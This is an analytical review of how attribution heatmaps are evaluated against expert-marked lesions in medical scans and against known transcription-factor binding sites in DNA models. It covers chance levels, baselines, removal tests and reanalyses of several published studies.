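Radiologists can mark where a disease is on a real scan, so researchers don't have to plant an artificial feature in it. They train a classifier on labels for whole images, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and compute a heatmap for each test scan. They then measure how well the heatmap matches a region that radiologists outlined and that was not used to train the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, trained a chest X-ray classifier on 223,414 labelled images without outlines and used outlines only for evaluation.

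The outline shows where the disease is, but few studies check whether the classifier relies on that region.

### Three overlap scores and their chance levels

The hit rate in the pointing game is the share of scans on which the heatmap's peak falls inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU) requires a threshold that turns the heatmap into a marked region. IoU is the area shared by the marked region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. The third score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the outline, usually counting only positive attributions.

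For a lesion that covers 2% of the image, the chance levels are:

| Score | Heatmap without information | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Its peak is at a random pixel | 2% |
| Share of attribution inside | It has the same value everywhere | 2% |
| IoU | It marks a random 2% of the pixels | about 1% |
| IoU | It marks the whole image | 2% |

If a lesion covers 2% of an image and a heatmap marks a random share q of the pixels, the expected overlap is 0.02q and the combined area is 0.02 + 0.98q. The chance level for IoU, the ratio of the two, therefore depends on how much the heatmap marks. IoU is also low for coarse maps. A heatmap that marks a fifth of the image, including the whole lesion, gets an IoU of only 10%, though its peak may well fall inside the lesion.

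These figures assume that a lesion could be anywhere, although most diseases have typical locations.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

In 2022, Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and occlusion, on 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and these outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists marked the same findings, so that the study could compare how closely the heatmaps and the experts matched the outlines.

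Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 24% lower and its hit rate 29% lower than those of the second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76% lower. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 128% higher than the radiologists'. Since IoU can't exceed 1, theirs was at most 0.44. Experts apparently disagree so much about where a consolidation ends that its outline is a poor standard for judging a heatmap.

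The classifier detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's peak fell on a device in only 36% of cases. Many of these devices are thin and Grad-CAM's cells are large, so the peak may often have landed just beside one. The network may also have used other signs of serious illness.

The heatmaps scored better on larger findings and came closer to the radiologists' scores on them. Part of this could be chance, since a random peak is also more likely to hit a large finding. IoU rose with the classifier's confidence, but Saporta and colleagues had erased the heatmap whenever the predicted probability was below a cutoff, so a low-confidence prediction for a real finding could automatically get an IoU of zero. When they considered only hits and misses on correctly detected findings, confidence was related to the hit rate for four of the ten types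 of finding.

Heatmaps of three-dimensional scans seem to have similar problems. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a 3D network without knowing which method had produced them. Of these maps, 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed accurately to the core of the lesion.

### A mask that ignores the scan

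Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a stricter comparison than chance. They averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data into one mask and scored it on every test scan. The mask shows where the disease typically appears, without using any information about the individual patient.

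Their test sets had 246 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 601 with pneumonia. They scored eight attribution methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines the results for all thresholds for marking a pixel. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie in the lesion, and recall is the share of the lesion that is marked. The chance level equals the lesion's share of the image, so it is 0.02 for a lesion covering 2%. The table gives the scores of the best and worst methods for an Inception network, and of networks trained directly on outlines or boxes.

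| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Smoothed IG | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which adds up IG attributions over whole regions of the image, was the only method that beat the average mask on either disease. On pneumothorax, four methods were significantly worse than the mask and three were about equal to it.

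Arun and colleagues also computed heatmaps for networks with random weights. On pneumonia, IG's maps matched the radiologists' boxes about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and smoothed IG's maps matched them better with random weights. A network with random weights has not been trained to detect pneumonia, so this overlap must come from the images and the method.

A separate test measured whether randomising the weights changed a heatmap at least as much as switching to a different patient's scan. XRAI failed on both diseases, even though it was the best at locating them. This may be because its regions mostly follow edges in the image, which stay the same when the weights change. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation passed on both. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original randomisation tests on photographs, so whether a method passes depends on the images and the pass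 mark.

Finally, they trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' heatmaps by structural similarity. On pneumothorax, the similarity was 0.64 for XRAI maps and only 0.18 for SmoothGrad maps. Two networks trained on outlines reached 0.98, but that figure is inflated because their output is blank over most of the image and two blank areas count as identical. Low similarity between heatmaps doesn't prove a fault in the attribution method, since two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different features.

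Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to detect or outline the disease if the goal is to find it. That is sensible advice for a doctor who wants to locate a pneumothorax, but it doesn't help a developer understand why a classifier reported one, because the new network's outline doesn't show how the classifier reached its result.

### Thresholds and lesion size

IoU depends on the threshold, and Aksoy (2025) argues in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that an arbitrary threshold can reverse the ranking of methods. Aksoy scores seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a ResNet-18 that distinguishes melanoma from other lesions, and proposes replacing the single threshold with the area under the IoU curve across 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

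| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| IG | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME rises from fourth place at the lowest of these thresholds to first at the highest, so the threshold matters. But XRAI is always first or second, and plain IG is always last of the seven methods. The paper's claim that thresholds can alter rankings "by over 200 percentage points" is misleading, because the figure comes from comparing IG's score at each threshold with IG's own area under the curve, and IG's rank never changed.

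The new score also has a small flaw. Aksoy computes the area over a threshold range of length 0.9 but doesn't divide by that length, which makes every method's score 10% too low. For example, LIME's IoU is the same at all thresholds, so its area should equal its IoU, but it is 10% lower. The ranking of the methods is unaffected because all scores fall by the same proportion.

The test's lack of a chance level is a more serious problem. Each large lesion covers at least 14% of the image, so marking the entire image at every threshold would give an area of at least 0.13. Three of the seven methods scored less than that on large lesions, including plain IG at 0.087. Blur IG, which uses blurred versions of the image along its path, scored 0.096 on both small and large lesions, and Aksoy describes it as unaffected by size. But small lesions cover at most 7% of the image, so marking everything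 would give at most 0.06. Blur IG's score is therefore better than that of a fully marked image on small lesions but worse on large ones.

The outline may also be the wrong target here. Every photograph shows a lesion, and the classifier may identify its type from only part of it, such as an irregular border or a patch of unusual colour.

### Why a heatmap misses the lesion

A heatmap may overlap poorly with an expert's annotation because the heatmap is bad, because the classifier uses something else (such as the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax), or both. Saporta and colleagues couldn't tell which explained their results and concluded that heatmaps shouldn't be used to judge whether a model relies on the right region.

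Good overlap is ambiguous too, since an unfaithful heatmap may highlight a lesion just because it is bright or in a typical location.

Two further tests can separate the explanations. One replaces the lesion with healthy-looking tissue and records the change in the classifier's output. The other does the same to the region that the heatmap highlights. Both need a comparison with similar regions elsewhere in the scan. For a heatmap that misses the lesion, the results could be read as follows:

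| Replacing the lesion | Replacing the highlighted region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls | Little change | The heatmap is bad |
| Little change | Output falls | The classifier uses something other than the lesion |
| Output falls | Output falls | The classifier uses both, and the heatmap is incomplete |
| Little change | Little change | Unclear; either region may be enough without the other |

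Whatever replaces part of a scan has to be realistic. Black patches lowered a breast MRI classifier's confidence wherever they were placed. A generated healthy scan used as the replacement can differ from the original outside the lesion.

Neither Saporta and colleagues nor Aksoy ran these tests. Arun and colleagues randomised their classifiers' weights, but that test can't show what a trained model uses. They acknowledge that chest tubes and signs of a hospital stay could have influenced the classifiers while lying mostly outside the outlines.

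Changing the scan can also reveal a problem with heatmaps, without an expert's outline. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts had trouble identifying the altered ones. The AUROC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6% while its heatmaps stayed the same. A doctor clearly couldn't have detected the change from these heatmaps. But they might still have shown the right region, if the classifier used the same part of the scan as before and produced a different output from it.

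### Training a model for better overlap

Developers can also train a classifier to produce more consistent heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested a method that rewards a network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan matches the map of the original, flipped or cropped in the same way. Training doesn't use tumour outlines. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour to compare this method with standard training.

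| Measure | Standard training | Training with matched maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole patches (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap increased for all three tumour types, but the score improved on one removal test, worsened on another and didn't change on the third. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap is not evidence of better faithfulness. The differences on the removal tests are small compared with the variation between the five data splits, so they aren't evidence of worse faithfulness either.

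The results for each tumour type raise doubts about the removal tests. With standard training, average scores for pituitary tumours were low on both pixel insertion (0.43) and deletion (0.07), while those for meningiomas were high on both (0.96 and 0.69). Perhaps the network tends to classify any heavily altered scan as a meningioma. Pituitary heatmaps would then do well on deletion and badly on insertion whatever they highlighted. A random heatmap would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

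Earlier work found that the data set also has a shortcut, since tumour type can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including anatomy and which slice someone selected as representative. The standard network classified 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but its heatmap peak fell on the tumour in only 7% of them. The heatmaps could still be faithful if the network recognises the slice. Testing this would require removing the tumour from the images and checking whether the network's classification changes.

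In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, focused heatmaps of chest X-rays did badly on a test similar to insertion. A random order scored 0.683, better than XRAI (0.610) and Grad-CAM (0.594), whose maps had looked more focused and easier to understand. The paper advises caution with the test because its scores conflict with how the maps looked, which is a weak reason. A better reason is that random pixels spread over the whole scan may preserve its general appearance, which a single compact region can't do.

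### Mammograms of dense breasts

The most careful of these studies, Jaheen's *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), compares heatmaps between groups of patients. Dense breast tissue can hide cancers because it appears white on a mammogram, as many cancers do. Jaheen tests whether heatmaps also locate cancers less well in dense breasts, using 1,345 mammogram views of cancers from 751 patients. Jaheen trained each of three network architectures on five splits of the data, so that every view could be tested with a classifier trained without that patient's images.

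A peak counted as a hit if it fell within 5 millimetres of the lesion, and Jaheen calculated the chance of a random hit for each view. The second score, energy lift, compares the average attribution per pixel inside the lesion with the average in the rest of the breast, on a scale where each step of 1 doubles the ratio:

energy lift = log₂ (average attribution inside / average attribution outside)

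A uniform map has a lift of 0 whatever the lesion's size. If a lesion covers 2% of the breast and gets 4% of the attribution, the ratio is (0.04/0.02) / (0.96/0.98) = 2.04, and the lift is about 1. Jaheen also mixes in a small amount of a uniform map so that the lift stays finite when the lesion gets no attribution.

Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of the cancers in dense breasts and 58% of those in other breasts. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a random peak would hit slightly more often in the dense group. But 59% of the lesions in dense breasts were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in the others, and heatmaps scored much lower on calcifications than on solid masses. The table gives the dense group's result minus the other group's, before and after adjusting for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and similar factors.

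| Method | Hits per 100 cancers | Hits, adjusted | Energy lift | Energy lift, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −14.1 | −7.6 | −0.86 | −0.15 |
| IG | −10.4 | −3.7 | −0.62 | +0.10 |
| Occlusion | −12.7 | −6.8 | −1.27 | −0.56 |

Only occlusion's adjusted gap in energy lift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and that gap came mainly from one of the three architectures. Letting the adjustment differ between attribution methods fitted the data better, and the gap then shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant.

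The adjusted figures may understate the effect of breast density. Dense tissue hides some masses, which may be one reason the cancers found in dense breasts are more often calcifications. Adjusting for lesion type would then remove part of density's real effect. When adjusted only for factors that precede density's effects, such as breast size, Grad-CAM's gap in energy lift was −0.51. The unadjusted figures reflect the heatmaps that patients with dense breasts actually receive.

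Jaheen also ran both kinds of test that can explain why a heatmap misses a lesion. Removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the cancer score more than removing the least highlighted ones in 94% to 99% of views, so the heatmaps were at least partly faithful to the classifiers. When Jaheen replaced the lesion with a fill based on the surrounding tissue, the score fell less in dense breasts than in others, even after adjustment. The classifiers therefore seem to rely less on the lesion in dense breasts, and some of the heatmaps' apparent failure there may accurately reflect how the classifiers behave.

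Two more controls indicate that the attribution methods' lower scores in dense breasts come partly from what the networks learned, not just from how visible the lesions are. A simple filter that marks small bright spots without using a classifier also scored lower in dense breasts, but the gap was smaller than for the attribution methods. Grad-CAM maps from networks with random weights had no gap.

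The lesion test is weaker in dense breasts, because filling a white lesion with the white tissue around it may change the image very little. A small fall in the score could therefore mean that the edit was too weak. The results are also averages over groups. It would be more useful to report, for the views where the heatmap missed the lesion, how often removing the lesion changed the classifier's score. That would give a rough count of bad and faithful heatmaps. The data set consists of scanned films of lesions that a radiologist had already found, so it can't show what happens with cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

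### Classifiers with a built-in heatmap

Making the heatmap part of the prediction also reduces the ambiguity. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) changes the end of an image network so that it produces a coarse grid of evidence for each class, and the average of the grid is the score for that class. If most of the evidence for pneumonia lies outside the lung, a separate attribution method can't be the cause, because none is used.

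This is less of a change than it seems for some common networks. ResNet-50 already averages its last feature maps over the image and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum first, in each cell of the grid, and then averaging gives the same score. Grad-CAM on that last layer produces the same grid up to a constant factor, except that it sets negative values to zero. The more important change is an optional penalty during training that pushes weak evidence towards zero. With this penalty, ResNet-50's accuracy was 94.1% on chest X-rays, compared with 95.3% for the standard network, and almost unchanged on retinal photographs.

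Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 retinal photographs and 40 cross-sectional retinal scans. On these images, the penalised ResNet's highest-ranked patches generally fell on marked lesions more often than those of five separate attribution methods. However, a cell in the last layer of a deep network draws on a large area of the image, so a high value over a lesion may come partly from something next to the lesion. Checking this requires removing the lesion and seeing whether the cell's value falls.

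## DNA models compared with known binding sites

Transcription factors are proteins that regulate genes by binding to short patterns in DNA called motifs. Motifs vary slightly (the factor GATA1, for example, binds to both GATAA and GATTA), so databases store a motif as the probability of each letter, or base, at each position. Biologists train networks to predict from a stretch of DNA whether a factor binds there, then use attributions to find which bases influenced the prediction. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) describes the common goal of these networks as finding motifs and the rules for combining them. The biologists mostly want to learn about the genome and only secondarily about the network.

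DNA is well suited to testing attributions. Experiments have mapped many binding sites, and a motif is usually only 6 to 21 bases long, so the correct region is small and has sharp edges. Replacing any base with another also gives a possible DNA sequence, which a laboratory can make and test.

In silico mutagenesis is the computer version of that experiment. It changes each base to each of the other three, reruns the model and records how the output changes. A sequence of 145 bases therefore needs 435 extra runs. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants* (Movva, Greenside and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that scores each base by the largest fall in output among its three substitutions. Like occlusion, in silico mutagenesis misses redundant features, such as two motifs when either alone is enough.

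### Baselines for a sequence of letters

A network usually receives each base as four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. None of the four letters represents the absence of a base, so researchers use several substitutes as baselines.

| Baseline or replacement | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Length | No base is coded as four zeros |
| Average base frequencies at every position | Typical composition | A blend of letters that no real sequence contains |
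| Shuffled letters | This sequence's composition | Loses the genome's preferences for certain neighbours |
| Shuffle that preserves pairs | Composition and the count of each neighbouring pair | Hides a model's reliance on either |
| N, the letter for an unknown base | Length | The model may have seen few Ns in training |

*Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* compares the all-zero baseline to a black image. Unlike black pixels, which appear in photographs, a position encoded as four zeros never appears in the training data if the network is trained only on complete sequences.

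Gradients from DNA models can contain noise that doesn't affect predictions. The four numbers that encode each position of real DNA sum to 1. Suppose c × (A + C + G + T − 1) is added to a trained network's output, where the letters stand for the four numbers at one position. The added term is zero for all real DNA, so no prediction changes, but all four gradients at that position rise by c. The training data can't determine c. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) removes this noise by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position, so 5, 3, 3 and 1 become 2, 0, 0 and −2. On simulated DNA, the correction consistently improved plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients (IG) and Expected Gradients. In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the model only on real letters.

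The same argument counts against the all-zero baseline for IG. The four numbers for each position sum to 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, so the base at that position gets an extra attribution of c. If the baseline is a shuffled sequence or average frequencies, the numbers sum to 1 along the whole path, and the extra terms cancel when the four letters' attributions are added.

A pair-preserving shuffle could turn ACAGA into AGACA. Both contain the adjacent pairs AC, CA, AG and GA once each, but the shuffle removes any motif that depends on the original order. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* uses 20 such shuffles of each sequence as baselines for a combination of DeepLIFT and SHAP. If a network responds only to composition, its output is about the same for the real and shuffled sequences, which leaves little difference to explain. Shuffled baselines are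 therefore good for finding motifs but bad for detecting that a network does not use them.

Other groups use a pool of sequences as the baseline. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* uses 500 random sequences, and *Cross-species analysis of enhancer logic using deep learning* uses 500 real regions from its own data. The real regions probably contain motifs, so a motif common among them will receive lower attribution scores. N, the symbol for an unknown base, serves mainly as a replacement value. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a tool for plant DNA, uses pair-preserving shuffles as the baseline for DeepLIFT but fills in Ns when it deletes short stretches.

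### Simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on random sequences of 200 bases, into which they inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for GATA1 and another factor, TAL1. They trained one network to detect GATA1, TAL1 and both together. All the attribution methods used the same baseline of average base frequencies. Guided Backpropagation times the input assigned importance to TAL1 motifs even for the GATA1 prediction. For the prediction that both were present, IG, gradient times input and the simplest form of DeepLIFT sometimes assigned no positive score to a clear TAL1 motif. A DeepLIFT rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately corrected this.

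A network can solve those tasks by checking whether one or two motifs are present. Majdandzic and colleagues used a harder task with 20,000 sequences. Positive sequences contain three to five motifs from a pool of 10, and negative ones contain motifs drawn in the same way from a pool of 100, so finding a motif is not enough to classify a sequence. *BaGGLS* (2025) simulates the transcription factor REST's motif, which has two parts that must appear in a particular order and a particular distance apart.

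Tseng and colleagues took the stretches of DNA that DeepLIFT-SHAP scored highly and clustered them into motifs, using both simulated and real data. The clusters included many of the relevant motifs, but also duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif. A pattern with no match is clearly an error in simulated DNA, but in real DNA it could be a motif that nobody has catalogued.

The DeepLIFT and Majdandzic simulations use backgrounds of independent random letters. Real regulatory regions differ from the rest of the genome in composition as well as motifs, so a network can use composition as a shortcut that is absent from these simulations.

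### Five methods on five transcription factors

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey how 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 used and checked explanations. Of these papers, 86% used a single explanation method, and nearly half relied on judging by eye whether the results made sense. Most showed one to three successes. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested explanations in a laboratory. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted labels. The search also covered work on proteins and gene expression, so the percentages describe a much wider field than DNA attributions.

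For a benchmark on real DNA, they then fine-tuned three pretrained networks (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict the binding of five transcription factors, and kept chromosome 9 for testing. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because their motifs give a strong signal, and GATA1 to be harder because its motif is short and variable. SP1 and TBP bind in regions with unusual composition, so a network might recognise the region without using the motif.

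The five explanation methods were IG, DeepLIFT, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at others. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. These low correlations overstate the disagreement that matters to a biologist, because most bases in a sequence lie outside the motif and the order of their small scores may be mostly noise.

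Zhou, Huang and Li also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring bases by intersection over union. DeepLIFT and IG had the highest value, 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared bases. Two random lists of 20 from a window of 512 bases would share fewer than one on average. The paper understates this overlap when it describes it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. It does not state the baselines for IG and DeepLIFT, so some of the disagreement may come from different baselines.

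Motif recovery is the fraction of a known motif covered by the stretch of DNA of the same length with the highest total attribution. The known positions came from UniBind, a database of binding sites. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, all five methods had a median recovery above 0.5 for CTCF. Medians for GATA1 and MAX were between 0.2 and 0.4, although MAX was expected to be easy. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences scored close to zero.

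The networks still predicted SP1 and TBP fairly well. Nucleotide Transformer v3 was 87% accurate for SP1 and 85% for TBP. Either it used the motifs and the attributions missed them, or it made its predictions without them.

A deletion test, which replaced the top-ranked bases with Ns, was inconclusive. For SP1 and TBP, the network's output averaged close to 1 over the whole test for every method. Zhou, Huang and Li conclude that no method reliably identified what drives the predictions. But an average that high means the network still predicted binding when most of the sequence was N, so no ranking of the bases could have scored well.

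### The chance level of motif recovery

In the unreviewed preprint *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) reanalyse this benchmark. They mainly object that the recovery scores are reported without a chance level, even though Zhou, Huang and Li recommend comparing attributions with random ones.

The chance level is easy to derive. Suppose a motif of length L lies well inside a window of N bases, and an attribution that carries no information picks a stretch of length L at random. The stretch can start at N − L + 1 positions. If it starts exactly where the motif does, it covers L bases, and every step to either side reduces the overlap by one. Adding up the overlaps over all starting positions gives

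L + 2 × [(L − 1) + (L − 2) + … + 1] = L + L(L − 1) = L²

The average overlap is therefore L² / (N − L + 1) bases. Dividing by L gives the expected share of the motif:

chance level = L / (N − L + 1)

CTCF's motif has 19 bases, so the chance level in a 512-base window is 19 / 494 = 0.0385. For MAX, whose motif has 10 bases, it is 10 / 503 = 0.0199. Across 268 factors in UniBind, differences in motif length alone make the chance level vary from 0.0118 to 0.0427.

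Motifs also tend to lie near the middle of the window, because researchers centre the windows on binding sites. Han and Kim simulate a chance level that allows for this, and for CTCF it rises to 0.0697. They then rescale recovery so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect:

corrected recovery = (recovery − chance) / (1 − chance)

For CTCF this is (0.586 − 0.0697) / (1 − 0.0697) = 0.555.

| Factor | Motif length | Recovery | Chance level | Corrected recovery |
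|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.586 | 0.0697 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.502 | 0.0443 | 0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.339 | 0.0364 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.013 | 0.0531 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.0478 | −0.041 |

Another table in the preprint gives a centre-biased chance level of 0.0888 for CTCF, which would lower its corrected recovery only to 0.546. A stricter comparison would be against always choosing the single most typical position, similar to the average mask used for X-rays.

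GATA1 ranks second even without the correction, and its recovery of 0.502 is higher than the median that Zhou, Huang and Li reported. The correction therefore doesn't explain GATA1's move from a failure to second place, which Han and Kim cite as evidence that the correction overturns the original classification. The original results had already placed MAX alongside GATA1. The correction matters most for SP1 and TBP, whose small positive scores are no better than guessing once corrected.

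The preprint gives conflicting sources for its recovery figures. One table caption attributes them to Han and Kim's own fine-tuned networks, but other passages describe them as values read from a plot by Zhou, Huang and Li. They probably come from Han and Kim's own networks, because the values Han and Kim read from that plot elsewhere imply a recovery of about 0.29 for GATA1, far from the reported 0.502.

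GATA1's second place also depends on the training run. Its corrected recovery ranged from 0.271 to 0.491 over five runs, while the networks' ability to predict binding barely changed. The lowest value is below those from all three MAX runs, which ranged from 0.276 to 0.326. The gap between the three recovered factors and the other two is much larger than this variation.

### Random sequences and sequences of Ns

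Han and Kim also ran their networks on inputs that should contain no evidence of binding. The last column of the table compares deletion tests that remove bases in order of their IG attributions with tests that remove them in random order. It gives the difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means that IG's order lowered the output more.

| Factor | Output on real sites | On random sequences | On all Ns | Advantage of IG's order |
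|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.596 | −0.13 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.060 | 1.39 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.032 | 2.32 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.187 | 1.19 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.200 | 1.02 |

For TBP and SP1, random sequences score higher than real binding sites, so the networks may not use the motifs. Random sequences may score higher because they, like many promoters, contain many Cs followed by a G, while most human DNA contains few. Simple classifiers that only count short words in the sequence also came within 0.1 of the full networks' AUROC for these two factors, compared with a gap of 0.319 for CTCF.

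Neither result is conclusive. Random sequences also score almost as high as real sites for MAX, yet IG recovers the MAX motif well above chance. Short words can include pieces of a motif, so a classifier that counts them may still use it. To test directly whether a model uses the motif, one can replace it with a different sequence of the same base composition and compare the effect with that of replacing an unrelated stretch of the same length.

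The shuffled baseline also has a problem here. If TBP's shuffled sequences scored as high as the random ones, the attributions for an average binding site would have to add up to 0.745 − 0.983 = −0.238. They would then explain why the site looks less like a binding site than its baseline does, which is not the question of interest.

The CTCF network has a different problem in that it predicts binding even for a sequence made entirely of Ns, which scores 0.596. On the sample used for the deletion test, the output starts at 0.676, falls to 0.555 after 32 bases are replaced with Ns, then rises to 0.767 after 128. The Ns themselves apparently raise the predicted binding, so the area under this curve is a poor measure of how well IG works.

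Ns also cause a problem when a benchmark compares networks. HyenaDNA reads one base at a time, but DNABERT-2 groups common runs of letters into tokens. Replacing 50 scattered bases with Ns breaks up these groups and raises the token count in a 512-base window from about 112 to 186. The deletion test then measures the response to the changed tokens as well as to the missing bases. Han and Kim point to a comparison by Kurth and colleagues that avoids this by removing whole tokens from DNABERT-2 while keeping the number of removed bases equal across networks.

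### Mutations computed by the model

Single-base mutations avoid both Ns and blank sequences. In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used them on a network that finds where cells start translating a gene into protein. They took 1,195 real human sequences that the network correctly classified as start sites and made every single-base change outside the start signal. The network classified 18,682 of the 717,000 mutated sequences as "not a start site".

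They then computed attributions for those sequences and counted a hit if the highest-scoring base fell in the mutated codon, the group of three bases that codes for one amino acid. For mutations in the Kozak sequence, the short region around the start signal, the highest-scoring base counted as a hit if it fell anywhere in that region.

| Method | All mutations | New stop codons | Other mutations after the start |
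|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 45.1% | 97.9% | 3.3% |
| IG | 44.3% | 96.5% | 3.6% |
| DeepLIFT | 41.9% | 96.7% | 2.3% |
| KernelSHAP | 7.0% | 11.4% | 2.5% |

A stop codon ends translation, so one just after the start is strong evidence against a start site. Three of these methods found that stop codon almost every time, but they did little better than chance on other mutations after the start. A random peak among 203 bases would land in a given codon about 1.5% of the time.

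The attributions for those mutations may still have been correct. If a sequence was barely classified as a start site, a minor change could alter its classification even if another base mattered more to the output. The attributions explain the output relative to their baseline, while the test checks whether they identify what changed from the unmutated sequence. If IG used the unmutated sequence as its baseline, it would identify every mutation correctly, because only the mutated base would differ. The test therefore partly measures whether a method's baseline is suited to finding mutations.

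### Mutations measured in the laboratory

Ozbulak and colleagues' mutations affect a model's output, and the model could be wrong about biology. Reporter assays measure biological effects directly. In these assays, a laboratory places a DNA fragment next to a gene, puts both into cells and measures how much RNA the gene produces. Movva and colleagues trained a network on such measurements for about 487,000 fragments of 145 bases.

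On new sequences, the network's best correlation with the measurements was 0.28. Repeated measurements correlated with each other at 0.40 on average, and Movva and colleagues argue that the network captures much of the signal in such noisy data. But they averaged the repeats before scoring the network, which removes some of the noise, so 0.40 is too low a benchmark. If the noise in two repeats is independent, a perfect model would correlate with their average at about √(2 × 0.40 / 1.40) = 0.76. At 0.28, the network still misses much of the signal, and a faithful attribution will reproduce its mistakes.

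In DeepLIFT attributions computed with pair-preserving shuffles as baselines, bases with stronger scores were more likely to lie in binding sites, with a correlation of 0.99 for positive scores. The correlation was presumably calculated across groups of bases with similar scores, so it shows a clear average trend but gives little information about how reliable an individual base's score is.

Measured mutations provide a better test. Movva and colleagues used a separate reporter assay that had measured both versions of 2,756 DNA variants linked to red blood cell disorders. Repeats of the assay correlated at 0.85, so noise can explain much less of any disagreement. A variant's measured effect is noisier than this correlation suggests, because it is a small difference between two measurements.

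Other groups use saturation mutagenesis, in which a laboratory makes every single-base change in a regulatory element and measures the effect of each. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics* correlates its network's in silico mutagenesis with such experiments on six enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. *Cross-species analysis of enhancer logic* does the same kind of mutagenesis on an enhancer of the gene IRF4, and *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* does it on elements of four genes, including LDLR.

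These comparisons test the network more than an attribution method, because in silico mutagenesis gives the network's actual response to each mutation. To test IG or DeepLIFT, researchers need the measured effect of mutating a base, the change in the network's output, and the base's attribution score. Suppose a mutation halves an enhancer's measured activity, but IG gives the mutated base a score near zero. If the network's output barely changes, the network is wrong and IG's score may reflect the network accurately. If the output also halves, the network has learned the effect and IG has missed it, perhaps because of its baseline.

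### Attribution, model or score

The evidence suggests that the near-zero recovery for SP1 and TBP comes more from the networks than from a failure of attribution. Removing the bases that IG ranked highest lowered the output by over one standard deviation more than removing random bases did, so IG found something other than the motif that the networks use. The training task let the networks separate binding sites from other DNA without using the motif. A better task would include negative sequences that match the positive ones in everything except the motif.

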